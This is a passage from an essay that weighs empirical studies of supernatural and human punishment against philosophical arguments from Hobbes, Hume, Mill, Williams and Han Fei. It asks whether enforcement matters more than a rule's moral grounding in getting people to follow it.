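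Purzycki and colleagues played the game in eight small-scale societies. Their main result, as Dominic Johnson reports in *Hand of the gods in human civilization* (2016), was that the more moralistic, knowledgeable and punishing people thought their god was, the more coins they allocated to distant strangers of their own religion. Belief in a god who rewards people did not explain the pattern. Lang and colleagues (2019) extended the project to 15 field sites and added a dictator game. According to Bendixen and colleagues, Lang's team found a "small but robust association" between seeing a god as watchful and punishing and sharing the coins less selfishly.

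Researchers can't randomly assign people's religious beliefs, so these results are correlations. Johnson notes that some people may be disposed both to be kind to strangers and to believe in punitive gods, but he replies that beliefs about lesser local spirits, who could also know things and punish people, were not associated with larger gifts to strangers. That counts against a general tendency to imagine harsh spirits as the explanation, but leaves others open, such as strict parents who teach their children both to fear God and to play fair.

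Townsend and colleagues randomly assigned some Ik participants in Uganda to hear a reminder of the possibility of supernatural punishment. Bendixen and colleagues report that people who had just heard it gave more to a needy, anonymous member of their community than people who hadn't. This is better evidence about fear than the word puzzles are, because the reminder was about punishment and the participants had a local tradition of expecting it. But the experiment again measured giving, not cheating.

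### What makes the god angry?

Belief in a god might lead someone to share coins fairly because he thinks fairness matters to the god, or because he thinks the god sees cheats and punishes them. Bendixen and colleagues tried to find out how much the first belief contributes. They asked people to list what angers an important local god, and calculated the share of each list that concerned harming or helping other people. A list of only theft and violence scored 1, and a list of only neglected rituals scored 0. They then compared the scores with how a little over 1,000 people at up to 15 sites had played each version of the games.

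The god's moral concerns did not reliably predict how people played. At four sites, including those among the Hadza of Tanzania and on Mauritius, people with wholly moral lists were about 5 percentage points more likely to put a given coin in the stranger's cup, a difference of one and a half coins out of 30. The data from those sites were also consistent with almost no effect. Elsewhere the estimates were close to zero or slightly negative. In the dictator game, Hadza with moral lists were, if anything, more likely to give nothing. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the lists with people's ratings of how much the god cares about punishing theft, lying and murder. But people who thought their god knew a great deal generally played more fairly, as did people who thought he punished, though that pattern was less clear.

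People who believed that their god can see and punish tended to play more fairly, and that belief concerns the enforcement of moral rules rather than their grounding. People whose god cares how they treat one another did not reliably play more fairly than people whose god cares about rituals, as they should have if divine backing for a moral rule were enough to make people keep it.

The comparison is indirect, though, because a god can be angry about theft without being the reason theft is wrong. The researchers did not measure anyone's view of what grounds morality. They also chose gods whom local people already described as concerned with how people treat each other. Someone who left theft off his list may have taken it for granted.

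The result is also a small problem for the view that enforcement explains everything. A god who sees all but cares only about missed sacrifices has no reason to punish a man for putting a coin in the wrong cup. His knowledge and punishments should therefore matter most to people who think he also cares about fairness. Bendixen and colleagues looked for this combined effect but could not tell whether it existed, partly because they had too few participants. Until someone settles this, the players' fear of punishment is a reasonable but unestablished explanation of the pattern.

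### Villages and cities in China

In *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019) side with Locke's law of reputation. They studied 501 people in 17 communities in northwestern China, including Muslims, Buddhists and atheists. Each person chose two institutions from a list of four: two charities, a mosque and a Buddhist monastery. In each of two rounds, the person received 10 yuan and could keep it or donate any part to one of the chosen institutions, in front of whoever was around.

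People in villages and small towns gave away the whole sum in 70.5% of their choices, compared with 56.7% for people in cities. People who were more active in religious life gave more, but belief in divine punishment and reward made no significant difference. Almost everyone in the smaller communities had lived there for over 20 years, while nearly half of those in cities had arrived within the last three years. Ge and colleagues conclude that villagers gave more because they had a reputation to protect.

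The same people also played a game in private, in which each rolled a die twice under a cover and reported one of the rolls. A report of one to five let the player keep 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 yuan, a six let the player keep nothing, and the institution got the rest. Honest players would keep 5 yuan on average. People whose money was going to a mosque or a monastery reported fours, worth 8 yuan, more often than chance would explain. Ge and colleagues suggest that cheats avoided claiming fives because that would look greedy, which would mean that some people willing to cheat a mosque or a monastery still worried about what the researchers would think of them.

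Communities with a stronger belief in divine punishment were no more honest in this game. But that analysis compared only 17 community averages, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Lang and colleagues found.

The evidence that concern about reputation explains the donations also has a gap. Ge and colleagues used community size as a proxy for this concern, but villages differ from cities in many other ways. They also counted the onlookers at each donation, a more direct measure of being watched, and found that the number did not predict donations. One neighbour may well matter more than ten strangers, in which case a simple count would miss the effect. Still, it is odd to attribute the donations to concern about reputation when the number of onlookers made no difference.

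Age did not predict donations either, which counts slightly against the idea that delay weakens the fear of God. The test is weak because the donations were public and some donors were atheists.

### Hell, heaven and forgiveness

Mill thought that believers discount hell because they expect mercy, and some experimental evidence supports this. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* (Shariff and Rhemtulla, 2012) describes a study in which students who saw God as angry and punitive cheated less on an academic task than those who saw him as comforting and forgiving.

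They also describe an experiment on petty theft. Christian participants spent ten minutes writing about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving or punishing human being, or something neutral. They then paid themselves, in private, for solving anagrams. Those who wrote about a forgiving God took nearly two dollars too much, while the other groups took less than 50 cents too much. Writing about a punishing God did not make people more honest than writing about something neutral, but the neutral group stole so little that there was hardly any room for improvement. The experiment therefore shows that thinking about a forgiving God can increase theft, but it leaves open whether thinking about a punishing God reduces it.

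Shariff and Rhemtulla compared surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries with official crime figures. Crime was lower in countries where more people believed in hell and higher where more people believed in heaven, with the other belief held constant in each case. The pattern held for eight of ten crimes, the exceptions being kidnapping and human trafficking. For the average crime rate, it also held after adjusting for national wealth, inequality, imprisonment and religious attendance.

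A rise of one standard deviation in belief in hell went with a fall of 1.94 standard deviations in crime, while the same rise in belief in heaven went with a rise of 1.96. Coefficients this large are possible only because the two beliefs nearly always go together. Two predictors cannot explain more than 100% of the variation in crime, so these coefficients imply a correlation between the two beliefs of at least about 0.87. Each belief taken alone would then have a correlation with crime of about 0.27 at most. The gap between the two beliefs, meaning how many people believe in heaven but not in hell, is what predicts crime.

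That gap plausibly measures how many people expect a reward without a threat. But Shariff and Rhemtulla point out that a society that believes in a forgiving God may come to value forgiveness in general, and so be softer on criminals. Human enforcement would then explain part of the pattern. The figures also do not show that the people who committed the crimes were the ones who disbelieved in hell, and police forces differ in how much crime they record. The data provide almost no evidence about Muslim countries in Asia, where over 90% of people believed in both heaven and hell.

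### Leaving punishment to God

A community that expects God to punish thieves may feel less need to punish them itself. Laurin, Shariff and colleagues tested this in five small studies in *Outsourcing punishment to God* (2012). In one, 55 students each believed they were watching one player divide $20 with another. Each student had $10 and could spend any of it to punish the first player for being selfish. Every dollar the student spent took three dollars from that player. Some students answered questions about God before playing, and others did so afterwards.

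Students who believed in a powerful God who controls events spent less on punishing selfish players in a game, but only if they had answered questions about their beliefs just beforehand. In another study, 72 Americans read about an executive who stole from his company to pay for his gambling. Those who believed in a controlling God, and had just been thinking about God, wanted to spend less tax money on catching and punishing the man. A further study suggested a reason, finding that people who agreed that punishment is up to God were less willing to pay for it themselves.

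When Laurin and colleagues held belief in a controlling God constant, people who were more religious punished more after a reminder of God, so religion as a whole did not make people lenient. Their samples were small, however, and research on such reminders has replicated poorly. Nine studies by Kupor, Laurin and Levav suggested that reminders of God make people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two preregistered replications, with 1,104 participants, that did not find this effect.

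If the finding is right, divine and human enforcement can substitute for each other, so one cannot simply add the two threats together. In the invented example of the thief on the empty street, a human threat of 18 and a divine threat of 52 together deterred him from taking a wallet worth 60. Suppose that his neighbours, trusting God to deal with thieves, now punish them a third as often. The human threat falls to 6 and the total to 58, which is less than the wallet is worth, so he takes it.

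An opportunist who doesn't believe in God does even better in such a place, because he faces only the weakened threat of human punishment. Laurin and colleagues recognise that people who do not fear God could exploit such a system. They suggest that successful religions protect themselves with rituals and sacrifices that an unbeliever would find too burdensome to fake, so that believers can concentrate on policing one another's faith and worry less about each crime. Locke's refusal to tolerate atheists looks rather like such a policy.

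### Did punishing gods build large societies?

The historical half of the hypothesis is more disputed. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Whitehouse and colleagues used a database of past societies to argue that moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large and complex. Beheim and colleagues (2021) showed that this conclusion depended on counting moralising gods as absent wherever the database had no information about them. *Nature* retracted the 2019 paper in 2021. The retraction removed an argument against the historical claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

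Small societies without writing leave little evidence of what they thought their gods wanted. Where anthropologists have looked closely, they have often found belief in spirits that punish at least some wrongs. Bourrat and Viciana describe a survey of 18 hunter-gatherer societies, all of which had supernatural penalties for some kind of immoral act. Only 8 had one for murder, while 13 had one for breaking rules about food. If small societies already believed in punishing spirits, that belief can't by itself explain why some societies grew large.

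People might maintain belief in punishing gods even if it does little to improve behaviour. Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing*, argue that people endorse supernatural punishment when they think it is needed to make *others* cooperate, whether or not it works. A villager who wants his neighbours to leave his goats alone has a reason to tell them that the spirits punish thieves, and to object when somebody denies it. On this account, the popularity of punishing gods is evidence of how much people distrust one another, but only weak evidence that belief in them improves behaviour.

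## Where does enforcement by other people fail?

Villagers who tell one another that the spirits punish thieves can also punish a thief themselves. The easiest way is gossip. A woman who sees a neighbour pocket someone's wallet tells people who weren't there, with almost no effort or risk, and he begins to lose his reputation. Those who hear the story may then exclude him, by refusing to hire him, lend him money or invite him in. Economists call a penalty "costly punishment" if the punisher has to sacrifice something to impose it, such as her time or safety. Police and courts carry out legal punishment, and everybody pays for them through taxes.

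Groups also have rules about which of these penalties are acceptable. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* calls these rules "metanorms" and notes that people who punish too freely can start harmful conflicts.

Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, asked 257 Dutch participants to report every day for two weeks on behaviour they considered immoral or improper. Participants had gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted him in 35.4% and avoided him in 34.8%, sometimes doing more than one of these. People may exaggerate how often they stand up to somebody, but even by their own account they did not confront the offender in most cases.

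In Bentham's condition, G < C × P × D × S, P is the chance that an enforcer catches and punishes the defier. With human enforcers, P is the chance that somebody finds out multiplied by the chance that whoever finds out does something about it. If each chance is one half, P is only a quarter.

### The Foole and his confederates

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined injustice as breaking a covenant, or binding agreement. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), he introduces the Foole, who has said in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them. But he thinks each person is in charge of his own survival and contentment, and he asks why it would be unreasonable to break a covenant when doing so benefits him. The Foole doesn't believe in God, so he has no fear of hell. He is especially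 interested in crimes that benefit the criminal so much that he can ignore what other people say about him or could do to him, such as seizing a kingdom.

Hobbes answers that without a government nobody can survive on his own strength, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenants shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him, and no group that understood this would take him in or keep him. If a group does keep him, it has made a mistake he couldn't reasonably have counted on, so breaking his covenants was still reckless even though it turned out well. Hobbes argues similarly that a rebel can't expect to succeed in seizing a throne, and that if he does, he teaches others to rebel against him.

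Enforcement by other people works less well against a Foole who keeps his principles to himself than against one who announces them. Hobbes writes that a man who breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks it reasonable to do so, but he declares nothing if nobody discovers the breach.

Hobbes could reply that the penalty is too large to risk. Suppose a man would gain 100 by breaking a covenant and lose 5,000 if he were exiled, because he would probably die. He should keep his word if the chance of discovery is more than 2%. If he could move to the next town and lose only 500, the chance would have to be more than 20%. So the argument is strongest for small bands in constant danger, and it weakens as life becomes safer and starting again among strangers gets easier.

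Hobbes relied on punishment as well as prudence. He thought that covenants are valid only once a power exists to enforce them "by the terror of some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect", which is close to Bentham's first rule. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* calls the line between the Foole's views and Hobbes's own "very fine indeed". Both judge an act by whether it serves the person who does it, so Hobbes can only tell the Foole that he has misjudged the odds. Hobbes admires people who scorn to live by fraud, but says this "gallantness of courage" is "rarely found".

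### The sensible knave

Hume's version of this character, the sensible knave, has smaller ambitions and is harder to catch. He appears near the end of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He agrees that no society could survive without rules about property, and that honesty is generally the best policy. He follows that policy except when a theft would add a good deal to his fortune and do society no noticeable harm.

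Hume admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that convinces him. He tells honest readers that they needn't envy the knave, because they value peace of mind and a clear conscience more than money. They also often see knaves who mean to cheat moderately and secretly give in to a temptation they can't resist, after which nobody trusts them again. Hume adds that even a knave who is never found out has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

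Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, thinks none of this would move the knave. Such peace of mind matters only to people who already care about being honest. According to Pigden, Hume comes close to the tautology that people who care more about doing right than about money care more about doing right than about money. And the ruin of overconfident knaves doesn't show that a cautious one will fail.

Hume's point about temptation is a little better than that. If the knave has a 2% chance of being caught each time he steals, his chance of being caught at least once in fifty thefts is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If he steals only three times in his life, it is about 6%. Hume's argument is therefore good against habitual theft but poor against a few well-chosen thefts.

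Hume could concede this because he thought most people hate treachery too much to live like the knave. The knave can also do only limited damage, since he has to behave well wherever anyone might see him.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Even when everybody knows who broke a rule, somebody still has to punish the offender. Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter 2008), four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who contributed nothing, so it is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. The players then see what the others contributed and can buy deduction points. Each point costs the buyer 1 token and takes 3 from the player she chooses.

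Suppose that Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan each contribute either everything or nothing. These are their earnings:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone contributes | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Only Dan keeps his tokens | 24 | 24 | 24 | 44 |
| Ann, Ben and Cara then buy 2 points each against Dan | 22 | 22 | 22 | 26 |
| Only Ann and Ben buy 2 points each against him | 22 | 22 | 24 | 32 |

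Dan gains 12 by keeping his tokens while the others contribute. If each of them spends 2 tokens on punishing him, he loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. But Cara can save 2 tokens by leaving the punishment to Ann and Ben. Dan then loses only 12 and ends up with 32, the same as he would have earned by contributing, so the threat no longer gives him a reason to contribute. Ann and Ben can reason the same way. If all three do, nobody punishes Dan, and selfish players who foresee this will contribute nothing.

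Dan is a free rider, because he benefits from the project without paying for it. Cara is a second-order free rider, because she pays for the project but not for the punishment that protects it. Ann and Ben could punish Cara as well, but that would cost them more tokens, and each would again prefer to leave it to the other.

In *Fear of supernatural punishment can harmonize human societies with nature*, Shibasaki, Nakawake and colleagues note that punishers must also spend time watching people and may suffer retaliation. Supernatural punishment avoids the problem, since nobody has to spend that time or risk retaliation.

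### Punishing the people who contribute

Many people punish free riders even when they gain nothing by it. Gächter and another economist, Ernst Fehr, reported in 2002 that cooperation flourished when players could punish one another and broke down when they couldn't. The punishers seemed to act out of anger.

Herrmann and colleagues later ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the members of a group stayed together throughout. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different in different places. These six cities show the range:

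| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, although the evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. The main reason seems to be what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which is punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in Boston hardly ever did this, but students in some cities punished generous players as harshly as they punished free riders. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.90.

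Revenge is a likely motive. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished more high contributors in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Some of this punishment may have been well meant, since a player who gave 5 tokens might fine another who also gave 5, hoping he would give more. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. With only 16 groups of students, that pattern doesn't show what caused what.

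Even well-aimed punishment makes the group poorer at first. Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the buyer and 3 from her target. When Ann, Ben and Cara punish Dan, the group's total falls from 116 tokens to 92. The group can recover this loss only if Dan, or someone watching him, contributes more afterwards.

### A coffee cup on the platform

Telling off a stranger in person is much riskier than taking tokens from an anonymous student in a laboratory experiment. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, sent actresses to the two largest railway stations in Cologne. Each threw either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of litter onto the platform near a passenger who was standing alone. Only 59 of 404 passengers, about 15%, asked her to pick it up or expressed disapproval.

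Passengers were no more likely to object to the bag than to the cup, although people surveyed at the same stations thought the bag was worse. Where objecting was the only way to punish the actress, 21% objected to the bag, while laboratory results had suggested that 58.5% would. Among survey respondents who were bothered by the litter but would have said nothing, 54% of those asked about the cup and 67% of those asked about the bag gave fear of retaliation as their reason. Someone who commits a worse offence seems more dangerous to confront, so P may fall as the offence becomes more serious.

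In half of the trials, the actress dropped some books a few seconds after littering. About 12% of passengers helped her pick them up, compared with 42.9% in an earlier experiment at the same place, when she hadn't littered. Passengers who would never have confronted her could punish her safely by not helping. But she may not have known why they didn't help, in which case she learned nothing from it.

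Each passenger was alone, so they couldn't leave the matter to someone else, as Cara did. On a crowded platform, they might have been even less willing to speak. *Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) found that some people at the main subway station in Athens also punished strangers for breaking norms, men more often than women. *The Psychologist*, describing a later version of that study, reports that people seldom intervened where conditions had already deteriorated, so informal enforcement may be weakest where it is most needed.

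### The strong and their friends

Molho and colleagues found something similar among people who knew each other. Participants were less likely to confront an offender who had more power than they did, and more likely to gossip about him or avoid him. They were also less likely to confront people over the acts they considered most wrong. A powerful person who does something terrible may therefore face less direct criticism than a junior colleague who commits a minor offense.

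Gossip and avoidance can still hurt him, but rank can protect him from those too. Hume thought that knavery could benefit someone only in matters of property, because anyone who was openly selfish or ungrateful would soon suffer from a bad reputation. Pigden credits Jane Austen with seeing that this isn't true of everybody. Lady Catherine de Bourgh, in *Pride and Prejudice*, is arrogant and rude but never lacks flatterers. Pigden adds that a knave who treats his equals and superiors decently can often exploit people below him without losing any respect he needs. The Dutch diaries make this easy to believe, though novels can't establish how common it is.

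A man who breaks a rule and goes unpunished may even gain standing. *How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others* describes two studies in which people read about passengers travelling with or without a valid ticket. Rule-breakers who faced a sanction seemed less powerful to the readers than those who did not. These were reactions to short scenarios, but they suggest that a man whom nobody dares to punish will look stronger each time he breaks a rule, and so become harder to punish.

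A person doesn't need to be powerful to defy a moral rule if his friends approve of what he does. In an essay on Parliament, Hume calls honour "a great check upon mankind" but says it largely disappears when many people act together, because each is sure that his own party will approve. In another of his *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, he writes that people in a faction neglect honour and morality "without shame or remorse". He also thinks nobody is more stubborn about justice than the members of a faction founded on a principle, and he traces both to people's sociable nature.

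This fits Locke's law of opinion, under which people care most about what the company they keep thinks of them. A party member who forges votes is still obeying the part of public opinion that matters to him. In Bentham's terms, his friends' praise adds to his gain (G). If the other side's anger makes his friends praise him more, punishing him could do more harm than good.

### Enforcing the wrong rule

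Public opinion can also succeed completely in enforcing something dreadful. The duellists whom Grote and Mill described broke a religious rule and risked their lives because they feared other men's contempt.

Gossip, exclusion and fines work the same way whether the rule is good or bad. If the other three insisted on it, the fine of 18 tokens that would make Dan contribute 20 to the project would also make him throw 15 into the sea. Molho and colleagues let their participants decide what counted as improper. A person who thinks it improper to marry outside the faith can gossip about a mixed couple just as effectively as about a thief. An abolitionist who helps slaves escape may lose her friends, her job and her liberty, while a slave owner keeps his.

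Antisocial punishment is the closest thing to this in the experiments. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people who want everyone to behave alike may punish anyone who stands out, including the generous, and that low contributors may resent "do-gooders" who make them look bad. But they have better evidence for revenge than for either motive. The game shows that punishment can discourage good behaviour, but not that the players in Athens or Muscat shared a rule against generosity.

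### Partners, neighbours and police

Ann may not need to punish Dan if she can find a better partner. She loses little by leaving him and benefits directly, so she has no reason to wait for Cara to do it first. If everyone chooses partners this way, people with bad reputations suffer for it without anyone having to make a sacrifice to punish them.

Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, compared partner choice with punishment in groups of 4, 20 and 40. Each of 1,132 American participants decided once, online, whether to contribute 20 tokens or keep them. The researchers multiplied each group's total contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among its members, so keeping the tokens left a person 12 tokens better off than contributing them in a group of four, and 19.2 better off in a group of 40. Some participants knew that their decisions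 would be anonymous, some that members would see the decisions and then choose partners for a new task, and some that members could deduct tokens from one another.

Both threats increased contributions. The odds that a person contributed were 2.28 times as high with partner choice as with anonymity, and 1.70 times as high with punishment. Wu and colleagues found no significant change in either effect as groups grew, and concluded that both work regardless of group size. That conclusion may be too strong for punishment, because their estimates imply that it multiplied the odds by 2.78 in groups of four but only by about 1.3 in groups of 40, and a study of this size could have missed a real decline. The participants also made only one decision, for a slightly better chance of winning two dollars. The experiment shows that people in a large group respond to a threat of punishment, but it can't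 show that the group would keep paying to carry it out.

Repeated dealings help for a different reason. In the earlier example of the two neighbours, a finder who keeps the other's wallet gains 2, getting 5 instead of 3. If the other then keeps every wallet of his in return, he loses 1 each time, getting 2 instead of 3. He therefore does better by being honest if he expects at least three more such exchanges, but a traveller who is leaving tomorrow expects none.

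This works less well in groups, because Ann can't withhold her tokens from Dan without also withholding them from Ben and Cara. When the students in the 16 cities had no way to punish one another, contributions fell over time in almost every city, even though the same four people played together for ten rounds.

An institution can make Cara pay her share. Suppose each player must give 2 tokens of their earnings to a fund, and an official uses it to fine anyone who keeps his tokens or doesn't pay into the fund. If Dan breaks both rules, the other three players' payments still buy a fine of 18, which leaves him with 26. If he follows both, he ends up with 30, like everyone else. That is 2 fewer than each player would have if they could trust one another, and 10 more than if nobody contributed.

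Balafoutas and colleagues think their results help explain why societies develop pooled punishment and formal institutions, which reduce the threat of retaliation. A passenger who is afraid to speak to the litterer may be willing to help pay for a guard. Herrmann and colleagues make a similar case for leaving punishment to the state. They also suggest that good courts make informal penalties more effective, since people who trust the law are less inclined to take revenge.

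Institutions do less about the other failures. An official can't fine the sensible knave for a theft that nobody reports, and he can enforce a cruel law more thoroughly than any crowd of neighbours could. He also has power that he could abuse. Hume thought that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is a knave, although he believed this was false of most people. The design should make it in even a knave's interest to serve the public when in office. Otherwise, according to the political writers he was following, people have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which amounts to "no security at all".

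## Does enforcement matter more than grounding?

Hume's advice to design a government as if every man were a knave is equally good whether God or human custom makes knavery wrong. One can extend it into an argument about anyone who is determined to break a moral rule:

1. He can reject God's command as easily as he can reject other people's opinion.
2. Neither God's commanding a rule nor people's agreeing on it ensures that somebody will catch him and punish him.
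3. What he does depends on what he wants and what he expects to happen.
4. So if we change the ground of the rule but not his wants or expectations, he will act as he did before.
5. So only enforcement, or a change in his motives, will alter his conduct.

The first premise is empirical, and "as easily" is probably too strong. Bayle's soldier found it easier to defy God than to look like a coward, but someone brought up to fear God may find it easier to ignore his neighbours. The second is partly a matter of logic, because grounding a moral rule is different from enforcing it. But how often people punish wrongdoers is an empirical question, and the behaviour of passengers on the platforms in Cologne suggests that they often don't. Nobody can observe how often God punishes people after death.

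The third premise is nearly a truism about deliberate action, and the fourth step follows from it. But the fourth step shows less than it seems to, because persuading a man that God forbids theft might well change what he wants or expects. The argument therefore also needs the empirical claim that beliefs about what grounds morality seldom change people's desires or expectations.

The conclusion also leaves out some ways of changing what people do. A shopkeeper can lock the till. A law can also change behaviour by telling people something they didn't know, or by helping them coordinate, as the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues in a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*

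### Mill on the feeling of duty

In chapter III of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill answered people who doubted that anyone would feel bound by a morality based on general happiness. He distinguished external sanctions from an internal one. The external sanctions are the hope of favour and the fear of displeasure, from other people or from God, together with any love or sympathy we feel for them. The internal sanction is conscience, a pain we feel when we violate what we believe is our duty. Mill saw no reason why utilitarianism couldn't use both kinds.

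Mill argued that whether a person thinks duty is an objective fact or something only in human minds, "the force he is really urged by is his own subjective feeling". He was answering people who expected believers in objective duty to be more obedient. Nobody believes in objective duty more firmly than people believe in God, he wrote, yet apart from any reward or punishment the believer expects, belief in God affects conduct only through religious feeling. He added that people who have never heard of utilitarianism wonder whether they need to obey their consciences just as often as utilitarians wonder about it. For people who lack moral feeling, he wrote, "morality of any kind has no hold but through the external sanctions".

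Callcut (2009), in *Mill, Sentimentalism and the Problem of Moral Authority*, objects that Mill begs the question by assuming that people would still feel bound by morality if they stopped believing it had a source outside them. Callcut also explains why losing this belief might damage morality more than it damages selfishness. People will pursue their own interests whatever philosophers tell them about the nature of value, but they have traditionally put morality first because they thought it had a deeper status. If that's right, a man who gives up the belief could end up with a weaker conscience and still want the money in the wallet just as much.

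Mill's account of conscience partly supports his critics. He thought education and external sanctions could train the conscience in almost any direction, however absurd, but that wholly artificial moral feelings eventually yield to "the dissolving force of analysis". He expected utilitarian feelings to last because people naturally want to be in unity with one another. But if analysis can dissolve a moral feeling, what someone believes about its origin can affect how long they keep it.

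Mill may still be right about the short run. A man who changes his mind about metaethics probably won't treat a lost wallet differently the next day. The coin games in villages around the world also fit Mill's view, since what a god cares about did not reliably predict how people played. However, the researchers never asked anyone what grounds morality.

### What can a professor's argument do?

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the English philosopher Bernard Williams noticed an urgency in writers who wanted to justify morality. They seemed to think that without a justification we would have nothing to say to an amoralist. Williams asked why the amoralist should listen even if we had a justification, and what a professor's justification would do "when they break down the door, smash his spectacles, take him away".

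Krishnan and Queloz (2022), in *The shaken realist*, think the likely candidates for "they" include the Nazis and more recent regimes. Williams had watched the trials of the fallen junta's leaders in Argentina in the spring of 1985. He was also arguing against R.M. Hare, his former tutor, who held that a fanatical Nazi who thought ideally would acquire a preference against antisemitism. Williams was struck by how much power Hare gave to rational argument. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, takes the line about the professor as a reply to people who hoped to make academic moral philosophy a source of power in the world.

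Williams still saw a use for justifications. He thought philosophers should ask what to say *about* the amoralist instead of what to say *to* him, because their real audience is people who already live more or less ethically. A justification can reassure these people and help to hold their community together. In the professor's case, his argument won't stop the men at the door, but whether anyone comes to help him may depend on what his neighbours believe.

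### Molten gold

In the third century BCE, the Chinese philosopher Han Fei made a blunter case for enforcement in *The Five Vermin*. He describes a young man of bad character who doesn't change when his parents rail at him, his neighbours scold him or his teachers instruct him. The young man reforms out of terror when the magistrate sends soldiers to search for evildoers, though Han Fei doesn't say whether the change lasts after they leave.

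Han Fei thought that righteousness moves few people but that people readily submit to "authority", the English translation's word for the power of a ruler's position. His example in *The Five Vermin* is Confucius, who travelled everywhere teaching benevolence and won only seventy disciples. Han Fei says that Duke Ai of Lu was a mediocre man, yet everyone in his state submitted to him, including Confucius. The duke is an odd choice, because noble families held most of the power in Lu and eventually drove him into exile.

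Han Fei says that ordinary people won't throw away a few feet of cloth, but even the notorious Robber Zhi wouldn't pick up a hundred taels of molten gold, because it would certainly burn his hands. In terms of Bentham's condition, the burn is certain (P = 1) and immediate (D = 1), so it outweighs the value of the gold. Han Fei wanted a ruler's penalties to be equally inescapable, but a magistrate can punish a thief only after finding him.

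He also gives a reason to doubt that only penalties and motives matter. In the spring after a famine, he says, even the little boys of a family go without food, while after a good harvest people feast passing visitors. The difference is that they have more food, not that they care more for strangers than for their own children. A ruler who kept his people fed might therefore prevent many thefts without making them more afraid of punishment or improving their character.

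Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, argued for the importance of coercion in *The Force of Law* (2015). According to The New Rambler's *Coercion and the Law*, he thinks coercion is found everywhere in law but isn't conceptually necessary to it. He mainly disputes the idea that people commonly obey the law just because it is the law. A man who would never kill anyone isn't obeying the law against murder in this sense, since he would behave the same way if parliament repealed it. Schauer had already suggested in *Do People Obey the Law?* (2014) that people are less inclined to obey authority than most writers suppose.

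Schauer's view supports the numbered argument less than it seems to. He compares the force of penalties with people's respect for law as such, and he accepts that morality often leads people to do what the law also requires. If he is right, a new law without penalties may do little to restrain people who see nothing wrong with what it forbids. His view leaves open whether a belief about God or human agreement could persuade them that the forbidden conduct is wrong.

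### Being right and being obeyed

An obvious objection is that the argument shifts from whether a rule is valid to whether people follow it. The fact that murderers ignore a theory of what makes murder wrong does not refute the theory. Williams imagines someone making this objection to him, arguing that what matters is whether the amoralist *ought* to be convinced, not whether he will be.

The objection is correct, but the numbered argument is about practical security, not validity. Someone can accept all five steps and still think that God's command or human agreement makes murder wrong.

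The objection is also difficult for anyone who recommends a divine ground by warning of disorder. Dennis Prager, an American radio host writing in the Jewish Journal, argues that unless a God says murder is wrong, we can only believe that it is. He then asks what could have persuaded the Germanic tribes of early Europe to give up their violence, other than belief in a God who forbids murder "(and will punish murderers)". On Prager's theory, God's prohibition is enough to make murder wrong, so the punishment is there to make the tribes stop. A God who forbade murder and never punished it would ground the rule equally well, but warriors who admired strength might have taken little notice.

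Williams also replies by asking in what sense the amoralist ought to be convinced. Perhaps the amoralist is contradicting himself. But Williams quotes the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined showing an immoral man that something he accepts commits him to behaving morally. The man answers that, if he had to choose, "I would give up being consistent".

### Why do the enforcers enforce?

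Soldiers and magistrates also have to decide whether to obey. In *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, Smyth discusses an example from the philosopher Edward Craig, in which people who fear violent death set up a sovereign to protect them. When a rebellion breaks out, he orders them to suppress it. If they are loyal only because he keeps them safe, they should walk off the battlefield, since serving him has become the most likely way to get killed. He can protect them only if their loyalty has some other basis. Hume similarly thought that sultans and emperors might drive their subjects like animals but had to lead their own guards "like men, by their opinion".

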